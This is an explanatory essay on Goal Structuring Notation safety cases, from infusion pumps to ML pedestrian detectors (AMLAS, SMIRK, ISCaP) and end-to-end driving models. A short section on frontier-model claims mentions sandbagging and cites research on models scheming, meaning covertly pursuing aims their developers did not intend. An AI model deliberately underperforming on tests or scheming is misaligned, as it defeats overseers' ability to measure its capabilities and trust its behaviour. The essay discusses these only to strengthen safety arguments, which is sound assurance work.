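# Does Goal Structuring Notation suit safety arguments about trained AI models?

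## What is Goal Structuring Notation, and what does it assume about a system?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices write safety cases so that others, usually regulators or independent assessors, can check the reasoning as well as the test reports. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw that reasoning as a diagram, with a claim about the whole system at the top, narrower claims beneath it, and references to evidence at the bottom. The notation is widely used. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

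Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, use the example of a trial to explain why it helps to draw the argument even when the evidence is good. A jury that sees fingerprints and DNA results but hears no argument will struggle to decide how they relate to the defendant. It would also have good reason to doubt an argument presented without evidence.

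### The elements of the notation

The definitions below come from Version 3 of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

| Element | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, worded as a sentence that is either true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it |
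| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, document or other information that fixes the scope of a goal or strategy |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for using a particular goal or strategy |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below it | A claim for which the author has deliberately given no argument yet |

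Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads attach context, assumptions and justifications. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. One goal may support several others, so the diagram need not be a tree, although most examples look like one.

When an author draws solid arrows from a parent goal to two subgoals, the author commits to the claim that the subgoals, if both true, are enough to establish the parent. The strategy between them only describes this step. SCSC compares it to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra, and warns authors against hiding a claim inside a strategy, because nothing beneath the strategy can support it.

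"Sufficient" needs some care here. Assurance arguments are generally inductive, as SCSC acknowledges: true premises make the conclusion probable and do not prove it. A well-drawn diagram may therefore contain a bad argument, and a reviewer still has to judge each step. (Version 3 also has a dialectic extension, with which reviewers can draw defeaters, or stated reasons for doubt, into the diagram.)

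### A pump that must not overdose a patient

An infusion pump delivers fluid, usually a drug, into a patient's circulation at a rate that a nurse programs. It is a natural example because the US Food and Drug Administration had already recommended that pump makers justify their safety claims with an assurance case, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (2011). A safety case is one type of assurance case.

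Weinstock and Goodenough wrote part of a GSN case for an imaginary pump. It has barcode readers and a drug library, which is a store of recommended and absolute dose limits that the hospital sets. They list overinfusion among the hazards but leave that branch undeveloped, and work out the branches on battery failure and programming errors instead. A small structure for overdose can borrow many of their pieces:

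- Goal G1: In use on an adult ward, the pump keeps the risk of overdose acceptably low.
  - Context C1: the pump's design documents, the ward's procedures and the dose limits in the drug library.
  - Assumption A1: the physician has prescribed the right drug and dose.
- Strategy S1, beneath G1: argue over each identified cause of overdose.
  - Assumption A2: the list of causes includes every credible one.
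- Goal G2, beneath S1: The keypad design keeps wrong entries acceptably rare.
  - Goal G2.1: One finger cannot press two keys at once. Solution: the layout drawing, with key spacing.
  - Goal G2.2: One press does not register as two, turning 5 into 55. Solutions: the keypad design document and the error log.
- Goal G3, beneath S1: The pump gives a warning whenever a programmed dose exceeds the library's limit for that drug and patient. Solution: test results for the limit check.
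- Goal G4, beneath S1: However often the patient presses the button for extra painkiller, the total dose stays within the limit. Solution: test results for the button's lockout.
- Goal G5, beneath S1: Faults in the pumping mechanism do not cause an overdose. Undeveloped.

G1 is worded as a claim about reducing a hazard, which leaves room for warnings and human intervention. Weinstock and Goodenough point out that no pump can meet the more obvious goal, "the pump delivers the prescribed amount", since a nurse may key in a rate that nobody prescribed. A1 deals with an error that the pump cannot catch, such as a physician writing amoxicillin (an antibiotic) when they mean acenocoumarol (an anticoagulant). That danger still exists under the assumption, but somebody else's safety procedures have to deal with it. The argument for G1 is incomplete while G5 is undeveloped, however good the keypad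 tests are.

### What the division relies on

Decomposition means replacing one claim with several narrower claims that together are meant to establish it. It works fairly well for the pump because of four facts about pumps and their builders, none of which comes from GSN.

First, the pump has a specified function. The prescription fixes an amount and the library fixes limits, so "overdose" has a definite meaning and G3 is either true or false of any dose the nurse enters. Weinstock and Goodenough's battery requirement is even more precise, since alarms must start 10 to 15 minutes before the power runs out. They also show that such a requirement establishes little by itself, because 10 minutes may be too short for a nurse to reach the pump, or the nurse may not hear the alarm. A specification helps the safety argument only if its author can trace it back to a harm. SCSC notes that the word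 "safe" can stay undefined at the top of the structure, because the supporting argument spells out its meaning. Claims at the bottom rest directly on test results, so their terms must be defined.

The strategy also needs a hazard list that someone can argue is complete. S1 divides G1 by cause, so a cause missing from the list is also missing from the argument, and evidence under G2 to G5 cannot reveal the gap. SCSC gives a similar example of an assumption, attaching "All credible hazards have been identified" to a strategy of eliminating hazards. Nobody can prove such a statement, but there is some support for it in the case of a pump, because the device does one job and many people have studied how it goes wrong. A University of Pennsylvania project set out to identify hazards, causes and control measures common to all types of medical infusion pump, whatever their hardware. An analyst could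 still miss a hazard by thinking only about doses. For example, Weinstock and Goodenough mention that a pump on a top-heavy stand can fall on the patient.

One engineer can test the keypad on a bench while another tests the limit check, and both results should still hold once the parts are inside the same case. SCSC uses the term "divide and conquer" for arguing that a system is safe because subsystems A, B and C are safe. This inference fails if safe parts can combine dangerously, which can happen even in a pump. Weinstock and Goodenough observe that an alarm that is loud enough in an empty room may be inaudible among competing alarms. The argument then needs a further goal about alarms sounding together, which engineers can write because they know which parts affect one another and through what channels. Pieces of evidence may not be independent either. Two analyses that start from the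 same flawed model of the system give less support than two independent analyses would, a weakness that SCSC lists under "dependency".

Last, the evidence has to bear directly on the claim above it. A drawing of the key spacing nearly settles G2.1. A certificate that the manufacturer followed a sound design process would not, and SCSC classes process evidence for a claim about a product as indirect. Test results for an earlier version of the software may also not be relevant. Direct evidence also depends on knowing which conditions to vary. Old batteries lose power faster than new ones, and a heavier electrical load drains a battery sooner, so Weinstock and Goodenough want the alarm tests to mix battery ages and loads. They can specify this because engineers understand how battery tests can mislead. The error log under G2.2 is weaker evidence. Weinstock and Goodenough consider a history of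 few recorded problems only indirect evidence that a hazard is under control, so it makes sense to pair the log with the design document.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the main rival notation, relies on the same four things. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from the firm that developed it, describes three elements: a claim that is true or false, a reference to evidence, and an argument node that explains how subclaims or evidence support the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds five standard moves, or "blocks": dividing a claim into parts (decomposition), exchanging a claim about one object for a claim about an equivalent one (substitution), making a claim more precise (concretion), calculating or proving a value, and attaching evidence. A side claim justifies each move, so a reviewer can challenge, for example, the reason for thinking that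 the parts together establish the original claim. Authors sometimes skip the argument node. Feakins and colleagues object that one CAE framework for AI, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack with evidence alone. Adelard treats the node as optional only where the step is straightforward or the audience understands it well, and a step from test results to "no risk" hardly meets either condition.

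### Trained models and three kinds of claim

A trained model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Engineers choose a structure, typically a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with thousands to many billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They also choose a set of examples and a formula for scoring the network's output. A training procedure then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce it.

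Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters. An engineer can find the line in the pump's software that compares a dose with its limit and work out what will happen at 55 milligrams. A network that recognizes pedestrians has no line that defines a pedestrian. A person can read its code, which describes the arithmetic, and its parameters, but generally can't tell from them which images the network will get wrong. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computation, aims to change this, but for now people learn what a trained model does mainly by running it.

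Feakins and colleagues think that safety arguments about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, rely too heavily on this sort of testing. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. They want safety cases to cover the choice of training data, later training and monitoring after release. Their complaint about missing evidence is fair, but a training decision differs from the design of a wing because it makes some behavior more or less likely without specifying it. Their own example, a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, shows this. Developers cannot remove all the relevant text from such a large body of training data, and further training on human ratings of the model's answers is imperfect, so they add another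 safeguard. Somebody still has to run the model to find out how much each measure achieved. Feakins and colleagues don't expect mathematical proof to fill the gap either, since formal methods are hard to apply even to much simpler software.

If so much of the evidence comes from tests, the claim in the goal it supports matters a good deal. Suppose a developer gives a model fifty hacking tasks and the model completes none.

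A claim of measured performance covers only the test result, for example that the model completed none of fifty specific tasks with given tools and a time limit. A behavioral evaluation, a test that scores what a model does on set tasks, supports such a claim directly, much as the alarm tests support the battery requirement.

An inability claim is the stronger claim that the model could not cause a given harm even if it or its user tried. Using the fifty failures to support it requires separate arguments that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers put enough effort into bringing out the model's full ability (elicitation), and that the model was not deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

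A disposition claim, such as "The model will not help with an attack", is about what the model tends to do across situations, including untested ones. The fifty failures give little evidence about this claim, because a model may fail for lack of skill even when it tries to help, and a highly skilled model may still reliably refuse.

Claims about measured performance are easily mistaken for claims about disposition. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In that work, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, cut the rate of scheming measured in tests from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remainder may count as residual risk, the risk a developer knowingly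 accepts. That reading also requires the disposition claim that the model behaves much the same outside the tests as it did in them.

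## How does a GSN argument show that a trained perception component is safe?

A perception component takes in sensor data and reports what is around the vehicle, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian in a camera image. It suits GSN better than a general-purpose model does, because it has one task and its designers know what it is connected to. But the task can't be fully specified the way a hospital can specify a dose limit for the infusion pump. Nobody can write down rules for recognizing pedestrians from pixels that cover umbrellas, wheelchairs and people half hidden behind a van.

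Engineers use machine learning for this task partly because it works without such rules, with training examples taking the place of a specification. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) points out that this becomes a problem for rare events such as accidents, because developers still need concrete requirements to show that the system controls them. It describes a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from the component and the explicit requirements that engineers build and test against. Human drivers used to fill this gap without written requirements.

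### Dividing the claim by causes of error

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) was an early attempt to address the gap with a GSN argument. The argument's top goal is that the remaining risk from "functional insufficiencies" in an object detector is acceptable. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming of the intended function, as opposed to a broken part. For example, the network may overlook a child even though the camera works and the software runs as written. The established automotive standard, ISO 26262, mainly concerns malfunctions, so a detector could comply with it and still have this problem.

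A context element holds the detector's requirements, which take roughly this form: locate people from a distance X1, with lateral accuracy X2, a miss rate of X3 and a false alarm rate of X4. Burton and colleagues leave the values open because they depend on the vehicle's speed, its brakes and its other sensors. (They expected much vaguer requirements, such as "avoid collisions", for networks that do the whole driving task.) The strategy is then to argue over the known causes of insufficiency, with a goal for each:

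- The training data reflect a well-defined operating environment.
- The detector keeps working when the environment drifts away from the training data.
- It behaves uniformly across critical classes of situation, so that a tiny change in the image does not flip the answer.
- It tolerates differences between the computer that trained it and the one in the car.
- It tolerates changes to the surrounding system, such as a new lens or a different camera height.

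This argument has the same structure as the pump argument, but it lists causes of detection error instead of causes of overdose. Either argument can fail if a cause is missing from its list. The list of detection errors is also less well supported, because it came from a young research literature rather than long experience with one kind of device. Several of the goals are hard to call true or false. For example, it is unclear how much drift the detector must survive and how to measure it. Burton and colleagues proposed candidate evidence, including measures of data coverage, estimates of the network's uncertainty, tests on synthetic images and cross-checks against radar. They also said that the argument needed entirely new verification techniques. The 2017 structure is best read as a list of claims that someone would have to show are true.

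### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, from the University of York, supplies much of the missing procedure. It grew out of GSN argument patterns for machine learning that Picardi and colleagues published in 2020. A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples and finish training before release. Each of the six stages in AMLAS produces documents and ends with a pattern that uses them.

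| Stage | Goal at the top of the pattern | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | The arguments from the later stages |
| 2. Safety requirements | The model satisfies those allocated requirements | Expert review or simulation of the model-level requirements; verification results |
| 3. Data | The data for development and verification are sufficient | A justification of the data requirements; checks of the data against them |
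| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Internal test results; a log of development decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model satisfies each model-level requirement | Independent tests, formal proof or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still satisfies its allocated requirements inside the system | Integration tests; evidence that the system copes with the model's errors |

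Scoping connects the component to the vehicle. Its pattern includes an explicit assumption that the allocated requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption. If the vehicle's engineers gave the detector the wrong requirements, no evidence from the later stages will reveal the mistake.

Stage 2 addresses the semantic gap. In one example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that each bounding box be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. The pattern therefore needs one goal that the new requirements are a valid translation of the old ones, and another that the model meets them. The second goal splits into performance, or how well the model scores, and robustness, or whether it still does well on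 inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that risk generally can't be measured directly in a model, so these measures have to stand in for it. They are imperfect substitutes. For example, a plain accuracy score counts reading a 40 mph sign as 70 the same as reading it as 30, though the first error is more dangerous.

Hawkins and colleagues attach the data argument at an "assurance claim point", a mark that shows where the reader needs further grounds for confidence. They do not draw it as an ordinary subgoal because good data makes a good model possible but cannot guarantee one. Developers write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then check the data against each. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. For a detector of 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of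 obstruction make 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and every further dimension multiplies the total. A systematic check might find that no image shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues concede that completeness is out of reach for most practical systems, and ask developers to explain why the gaps they found do not matter.

Much of the support in stage 4 is a record of why the developers chose the type of model, its settings and the process. In the GSN standard's terms, this is indirect evidence. The internal test results are more direct, but developers use them to choose among candidate models, which favors a candidate that happened to suit those images. Stage 5 therefore uses separate verification data that the developers never see. The people who collect this data should try to make the model fail by including combinations that ordinary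 driving seldom produces, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

Stage 5 also allows formal proof, which can establish that small changes to an image's pixels will not alter the model's answer. Such a proof gives a user little evidence about how the model performs in rain. The pattern includes the goals that the test environment represents the real one and that the mathematical model behind a proof represents the trained network. Both deserve more attention, but Version 1 of the guidance leaves them undeveloped.

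By stage 6 the argument no longer relies on the model being right every time. For example, the vehicle may keep tracking a pedestrian whom the detector loses for a few frames, on the assumption that the person is still there. It may also monitor the light and return control to the driver when conditions fall outside those the developers assumed.

### SMIRK: from a missed pedestrian to a percentage

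In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues describe what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by anyone other than its inventors. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car. They kept the simulated environment very simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

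Radar finds an object and calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. One branch of the argument runs as follows:

- Hazard: SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake. The severity is very high, although the driver can still brake.
- System requirement: SMIRK starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
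- Component requirement: the component identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under four seconds.
- Performance requirement: within 50 m, the miss rate does not exceed 7%.
- Result: the network missed the pedestrian in 165 of 92,592 verification images, or 0.18%.

Engineers from a project partner that did not help develop the model led the verification. They used three human figures that were not in the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

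The network did worse on the opposite hazard, "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. The limit was 0.1 false detections per hundred images within 80 m, but the network produced 0.21, about half of them on pyramids. Borg and colleagues had foreseen this problem and added an out-of-distribution safeguard, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. This second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. The safeguard rejected every pyramid and cube and reduced false detections to 0.015 per hundred images.

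It also rejected people, which raised the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927, or 3.2% of the images. Borg and colleagues count the requirement as met because 3.2% is below the 7% limit, though this shows only that it is met on average.

The results are worse when broken down by type of pedestrian. The safeguard added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m: 13 of the woman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the construction worker. About 87,000 of the images within 50 m show a pedestrian, and the three figures followed the same scripted routes, so roughly 29,000 show the worker. His miss rate is therefore nearly 9%, which is above the limit. The paper checks the limit separately for children, whom it treats as the most troublesome group, but not for the worker. SMIRK's perception component is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The developers had trained it on a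 man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a suit, so the safeguard probably treated the construction worker as an unfamiliar object.

The next level of testing runs the whole system in simulation. Borg and colleagues selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 m away and ran toward a car traveling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s. This result still satisfies the system requirement, which covers only when to brake. The vehicle's own safety argument has to address whether braking comes early enough.

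These tests might not have exposed the problem with the construction worker. He appears in four of the scenarios, and the team ran each twice, the second time with slightly altered values. If a fault affected 9% of his encounters, eight such runs would miss it nearly half the time.

### What the division achieves

Although the worker's miss rate counts against AMLAS, the method also deserves credit for letting outsiders calculate that rate from the paper. It required Borg and colleagues to define the hazard, set a numerical target, divide the data into groups and publish the counts. A statement that the detector is 96% accurate would have shown none of this. A table also links each requirement on the model to the data requirements that support it. Anyone who doubts that SMIRK can handle running pedestrians can look up which scenarios include them, at what speeds, and how the network scored.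 This is an improvement on the 2017 structure, which gave no test for "robust".

The same traceability exposes a discrepancy between the requirements and the reported results. The requirements allow SMIRK to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of runs of five consecutive frames, but Borg and colleagues report the results against a limit of 3%. The network alone meets both limits, at 0.13%. With the safeguard on, the figure is 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two documents, and making such checks possible is much of the purpose of a safety case.

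### What it leaves to judgment

The numbers in a safety requirement also need justification, and SMIRK's have little. SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%, a figure taken from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues say they validated it empirically, first in a feasibility study and later through the system tests, so they have some reason to think it workable. But they do not derive it from an acceptable rate of injury. Hawkins and colleagues expect the vehicle's safety process to supply criteria for acceptable risk, taken from existing systems, standards or the views of stakeholders. Without that step, the 93%, like the pump's battery requirement, is precise but is little evidence of safety by itself.

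The measure can also make the component look less safe than it is. SMIRK's evaluation counts a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the area they cover together. A loose box around a distant child therefore counts as a false detection, although braking for that child would be right. Most of the false detections that remained after the safeguard were of this kind.

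The argument also depends on whether the data represent real roads. SMIRK's data cover their own list of cases very well. Eight human figures each walk or run through 616 scripted scenarios, with systematic changes of speed, angle and distance. But the list comes from the simulator's catalog, in which every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. The objects that should not trigger braking are five plain geometric solids. Borg and colleagues admit that hardly anything varies between scenes apart from the clouds, so the images without pedestrians are a weak test of false alarms. They think the requirements would carry over to a real vehicle, while the data and deployment stages would change the most. A real safety case would therefore have to redo a large part of the evidence.

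Real images would help, but they would not show that the data covers every relevant condition. Coverage is relative to the dimensions that somebody thought to list, and the list for a public road can always be extended.

Average accuracy is also weaker evidence about rare errors than the size of the test suggests. The 208,884 verification images come from fewer than 2,000 scripted scenarios, filmed at ten frames per second, so most images closely resemble their neighbors. Safety on the road depends on the chance of missing someone for long enough to hit them, and this depends on whether misses cluster. If each frame were an independent trial with miss rate p, the chance of at least two misses in five frames would be 1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴. With the safeguard on, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 m, which would give a little under 0.4%. The observed figure was 2.3%, about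 six times higher. A pedestrian whom SMIRK misses in one frame is evidently much more likely than others to be missed in the next.

SMIRK makes the clustering worse by permanently treating an object as an anomaly once the safeguard has rejected it, whatever later frames show. The justification is that only one object appears in each scenario. But a single wrong rejection can then prevent braking for a whole encounter, which a per-image miss rate does not capture.

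Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg reach a similar view about image classifiers for automated driving in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*. They say that overall accuracy is not enough to argue for safety, and that developers must also examine what causes deviations from the intended function. This returns to the 2017 strategy of dividing the claim by cause of error, and an argument seems to need both that and division by requirement. Dividing by requirement gives numbers to test, while dividing by cause shows testers which groups to separate before averaging. Here, "looks unlike the people in the training data" would have been a good cause to start with.

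### Standards since 2022

Much of this work predates any dedicated automotive standard for machine learning. Even ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies in general, was still a draft when Borg and colleagues wrote. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard, and it applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to construct a claim that no unreasonable risk remains. Its framework covers the system's whole life cycle, including safety requirements, data quality, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument.

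In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, followed with a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), which takes an object detector through the phases of that framework. Carmakers no longer have to invent the outline of such an argument, and assessors have a published document to compare it with. Developers still have to make the difficult choices, because ISO covers the principles of well-understood classes of machine learning but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, the kind of model inside SMIRK. Aviation has also moved cautiously. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the European regulator's first usable guidance on safety-related machine learning covered only applications that assist a human.

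Simon Burton, lead author on the 2017 paper, writes in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that a perfect assurance argument at design time will never be possible, even with better standards and tests, so developers must keep monitoring performance in the field. Monitoring can reveal wrong assumptions about the environment and weaknesses that testing missed. Ideally, he would let the safety requirements on the trained function grow with the quality of this evidence. The detector would start with a modest share of the responsibility for avoiding a collision and take on more as its record justified it.

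## What happens when one network does the whole driving task?

SMIRK's developers measured how often its network misses a pedestrian, but a passenger wants to know how often the car will crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, illustrate this gap with two example claims from a set of CAE templates for autonomous vehicles. One claim is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles. The other is about a component, an object detector that identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates do not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

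Cases that start from the vehicle can have the same gap. The top claim in the GSN framework of Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, is "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads." Salay and colleagues complain that the framework's most detailed claims are as general as "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design", and that none is about a component.

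### From a missed car to a crash

Salay and colleagues fill the gap with a GSN template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts from misperceptions, which are frames where the component's output differs from the truth. The component may miss an object, report one that isn't there, or get an object's position or speed wrong. Most misperceptions are harmless, such as briefly losing a car far down the road. ISCaP therefore counts only "hazardous misperception patterns", each of which combines two conditions:

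- A scenario in which some wrong behavior by the vehicle would cause a crash. For example, the vehicle is waiting to turn left while another car approaches.
- A sequence of misperceptions that would cause that behavior. The detector might miss the approaching car for several frames, or repeatedly misplace it so that the vehicle misjudges its speed.

The probability of a crash from one pattern is then a product of three terms:

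P(crash) = P(crash | scenario and misperceptions) × P(misperceptions | scenario) × P(scenario)

Each term gets its own goal with an upper limit. Another goal states that no misperception outside the pattern could cause a crash in that scenario. The limits for all patterns, plus one for crashes that no pattern covers, add up to a limit for the whole component. For these uncovered crashes, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This works only if automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers.

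Their worked example is a car that must brake for a stopped car ahead, using a laser-based detector that produces ten frames a second. Physics and simulation show that the shortest interruption of braking that could cause a crash lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The vehicle also has a tracker, which forgets an object only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 5 + 9 = 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames. If misses are independent and each has probability p, the chance of this is

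Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55.

Salay and colleagues expected crowded scenes to be harder, so they tested them separately.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on 14 or more misses | 0.00115% | 0.206% |

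The limit, weighted by how common each type of scene is, is about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 m, so this limit would allow one crash per 5,000 km, or about 320 per million miles. That is more than three times the 89 crashes in the example claim, from this scenario alone.

The true rate may be far lower, since they also assume that 14 misses always cause a crash. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit, even though the detector missed fewer cars in them. The limit for crowded scenes is high mainly because it rests on only 67 frames, so the developers should collect more crowded frames before they try to improve the detector.

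The assumption that misses are independent is harder to defend, since SMIRK's misses were clustered. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one in every thousand stopped cars was a car the detector never recognized, the risk per approach would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit.

### A network that outputs only driving actions

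An end-to-end driving system uses one trained network to turn sensor data into driving actions. ISCaP applies only in part, because identifying a misperception requires a perception output, such as a set of boxes, to compare with the truth. If the network outputs only steering and speed and fails to brake for a stopped car, an observer can't tell whether it missed the car or misjudged the distance. The scenario half of each pattern still applies, since a stopped car is dangerous whatever software is driving.

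One response is to look for parts inside the network. *UniSTPA* (2025) proposes a hazard analysis that treats perception, prediction and planning within an end-to-end model as separate modules, and searches for unsafe actions within and between them. This is reasonable for a network built in those stages but less useful for one without them. Even a staged network may pass on information that its readable outputs don't show.

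Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written or spoken language into driving actions, add another difficulty. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), they may hallucinate objects or misinterpret traffic situations, which could lead them to brake unnecessarily or fail to detect a pedestrian. A passenger can also give such a car a dangerous instruction.

Researchers published a partial GSN safety case in 2026 for one of these models, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator. Context elements under the top goal record that SimLingo relies on a camera, that other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, and that the system runs in a closed loop, so its actions affect what it sees next. The researchers split the claim that SimLingo is safe into goals based on what the system should do. One goal is that SimLingo rejects dangerous language instructions,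 and another is that it accepts safe ones. Each of these two goals has its own reusable argument pattern.

The argument needs the goal about accepting instructions because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the other goal but ignore a passenger who told it to stop for a fire ahead. Conventional hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong, so the researchers added "safe events", from which they derive the instructions that SimLingo should follow.

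They also found that the safety of an instruction depends heavily on context. "Turn left" is fine at an empty junction but dangerous when a car is approaching. Testing these goals therefore requires situations in which someone has labeled the instruction as safe or dangerous. To reject "turn left" for the right reason, SimLingo has to detect the approaching car. If it turns anyway, it may have failed to detect the car, misinterpreted the instruction, or processed both correctly and still followed the instruction. All three failures lower the same rate of correct rejections, so perception is still part of the argument but no longer has its own goal.

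Much of the safety case is not yet written. The researchers plan more patterns for ambiguous or malicious instructions, for inconsistencies between what the model sees and reads, and for uncertainty. Until those exist, the language goals don't cover a model that accepts a safe instruction and then hits a stopped car. Results from CARLA also need a further argument to support a claim about real roads.

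### Dividing by process instead

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) try a different division for AV2.0, an end-to-end system from the British company Wayve, where one of them works. They use Assurance 2.0, a method based on CAE that also records reasons for doubt, and divide the claim "the vehicle is acceptably safe" by phase of development: requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. The phases contain 15 stages in total. Each stage has claims about its people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and about how well each of these has been checked, so a full case would have at least 150 parts.

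This division works for any architecture because it hardly mentions the architecture, but it therefore reveals little about how the car drives. In the three parts that Chen and colleagues publish, the evidence consists of requirements documents, staff résumés, descriptions of monitoring methods, and reports that someone has checked all of these. Most of this is indirect evidence in the GSN standard's terms. A competent test manager makes good tests more likely, but a regulator would still need the results, which belong in a part of the case that Chen and colleagues do not publish. They concede that their present criteria for judging evidence are qualitative and not good enough for complex evidence.

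### The modular and end-to-end trees compared

| Level | Modular argument with ISCaP | SimLingo argument |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The vehicle is acceptably safe; beneath it, crashes from misperception stay under a limit | SimLingo is safe in the simulator |
| First division | By scenario in which wrong behavior causes a crash | By what the system should do, such as rejecting dangerous instructions |
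| Next division | By probability of crash, misperception and scenario, then by viewing conditions | By argument patterns for instructions, drawing on hazardous and safe events |
| Lowest claim about the network | It misses the car ahead in at most a given share of frames | It responds correctly to an instruction in a given situation |

The hazard list carries over best of the four things that made decomposition work for the infusion pump. Left turns and stopped cars are equally dangerous for both kinds of system, so an end-to-end case can reuse ISCaP's scenarios and their frequencies. Language input makes the list longer, and nobody can write down every sentence a passenger might say, but most of the resulting dangers are familiar, such as turning in front of another car.

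When one network does the whole driving task, only the vehicle as a whole still has a specified function, and it is still true or false that the car hit something. A single steering angle often isn't right or wrong in the way a detector's output for one frame is, because several angles may be equally safe and the outcome depends on what the car does next.

Developers can test the brakes separately from an end-to-end network, but testing parts of the network separately mostly fails. After retraining a detector, developers using ISCaP can rerun the frame tests and recalculate the limits higher in the argument. Retraining an end-to-end network could change its behavior in any scenario, so they would have to repeat the driving tests.

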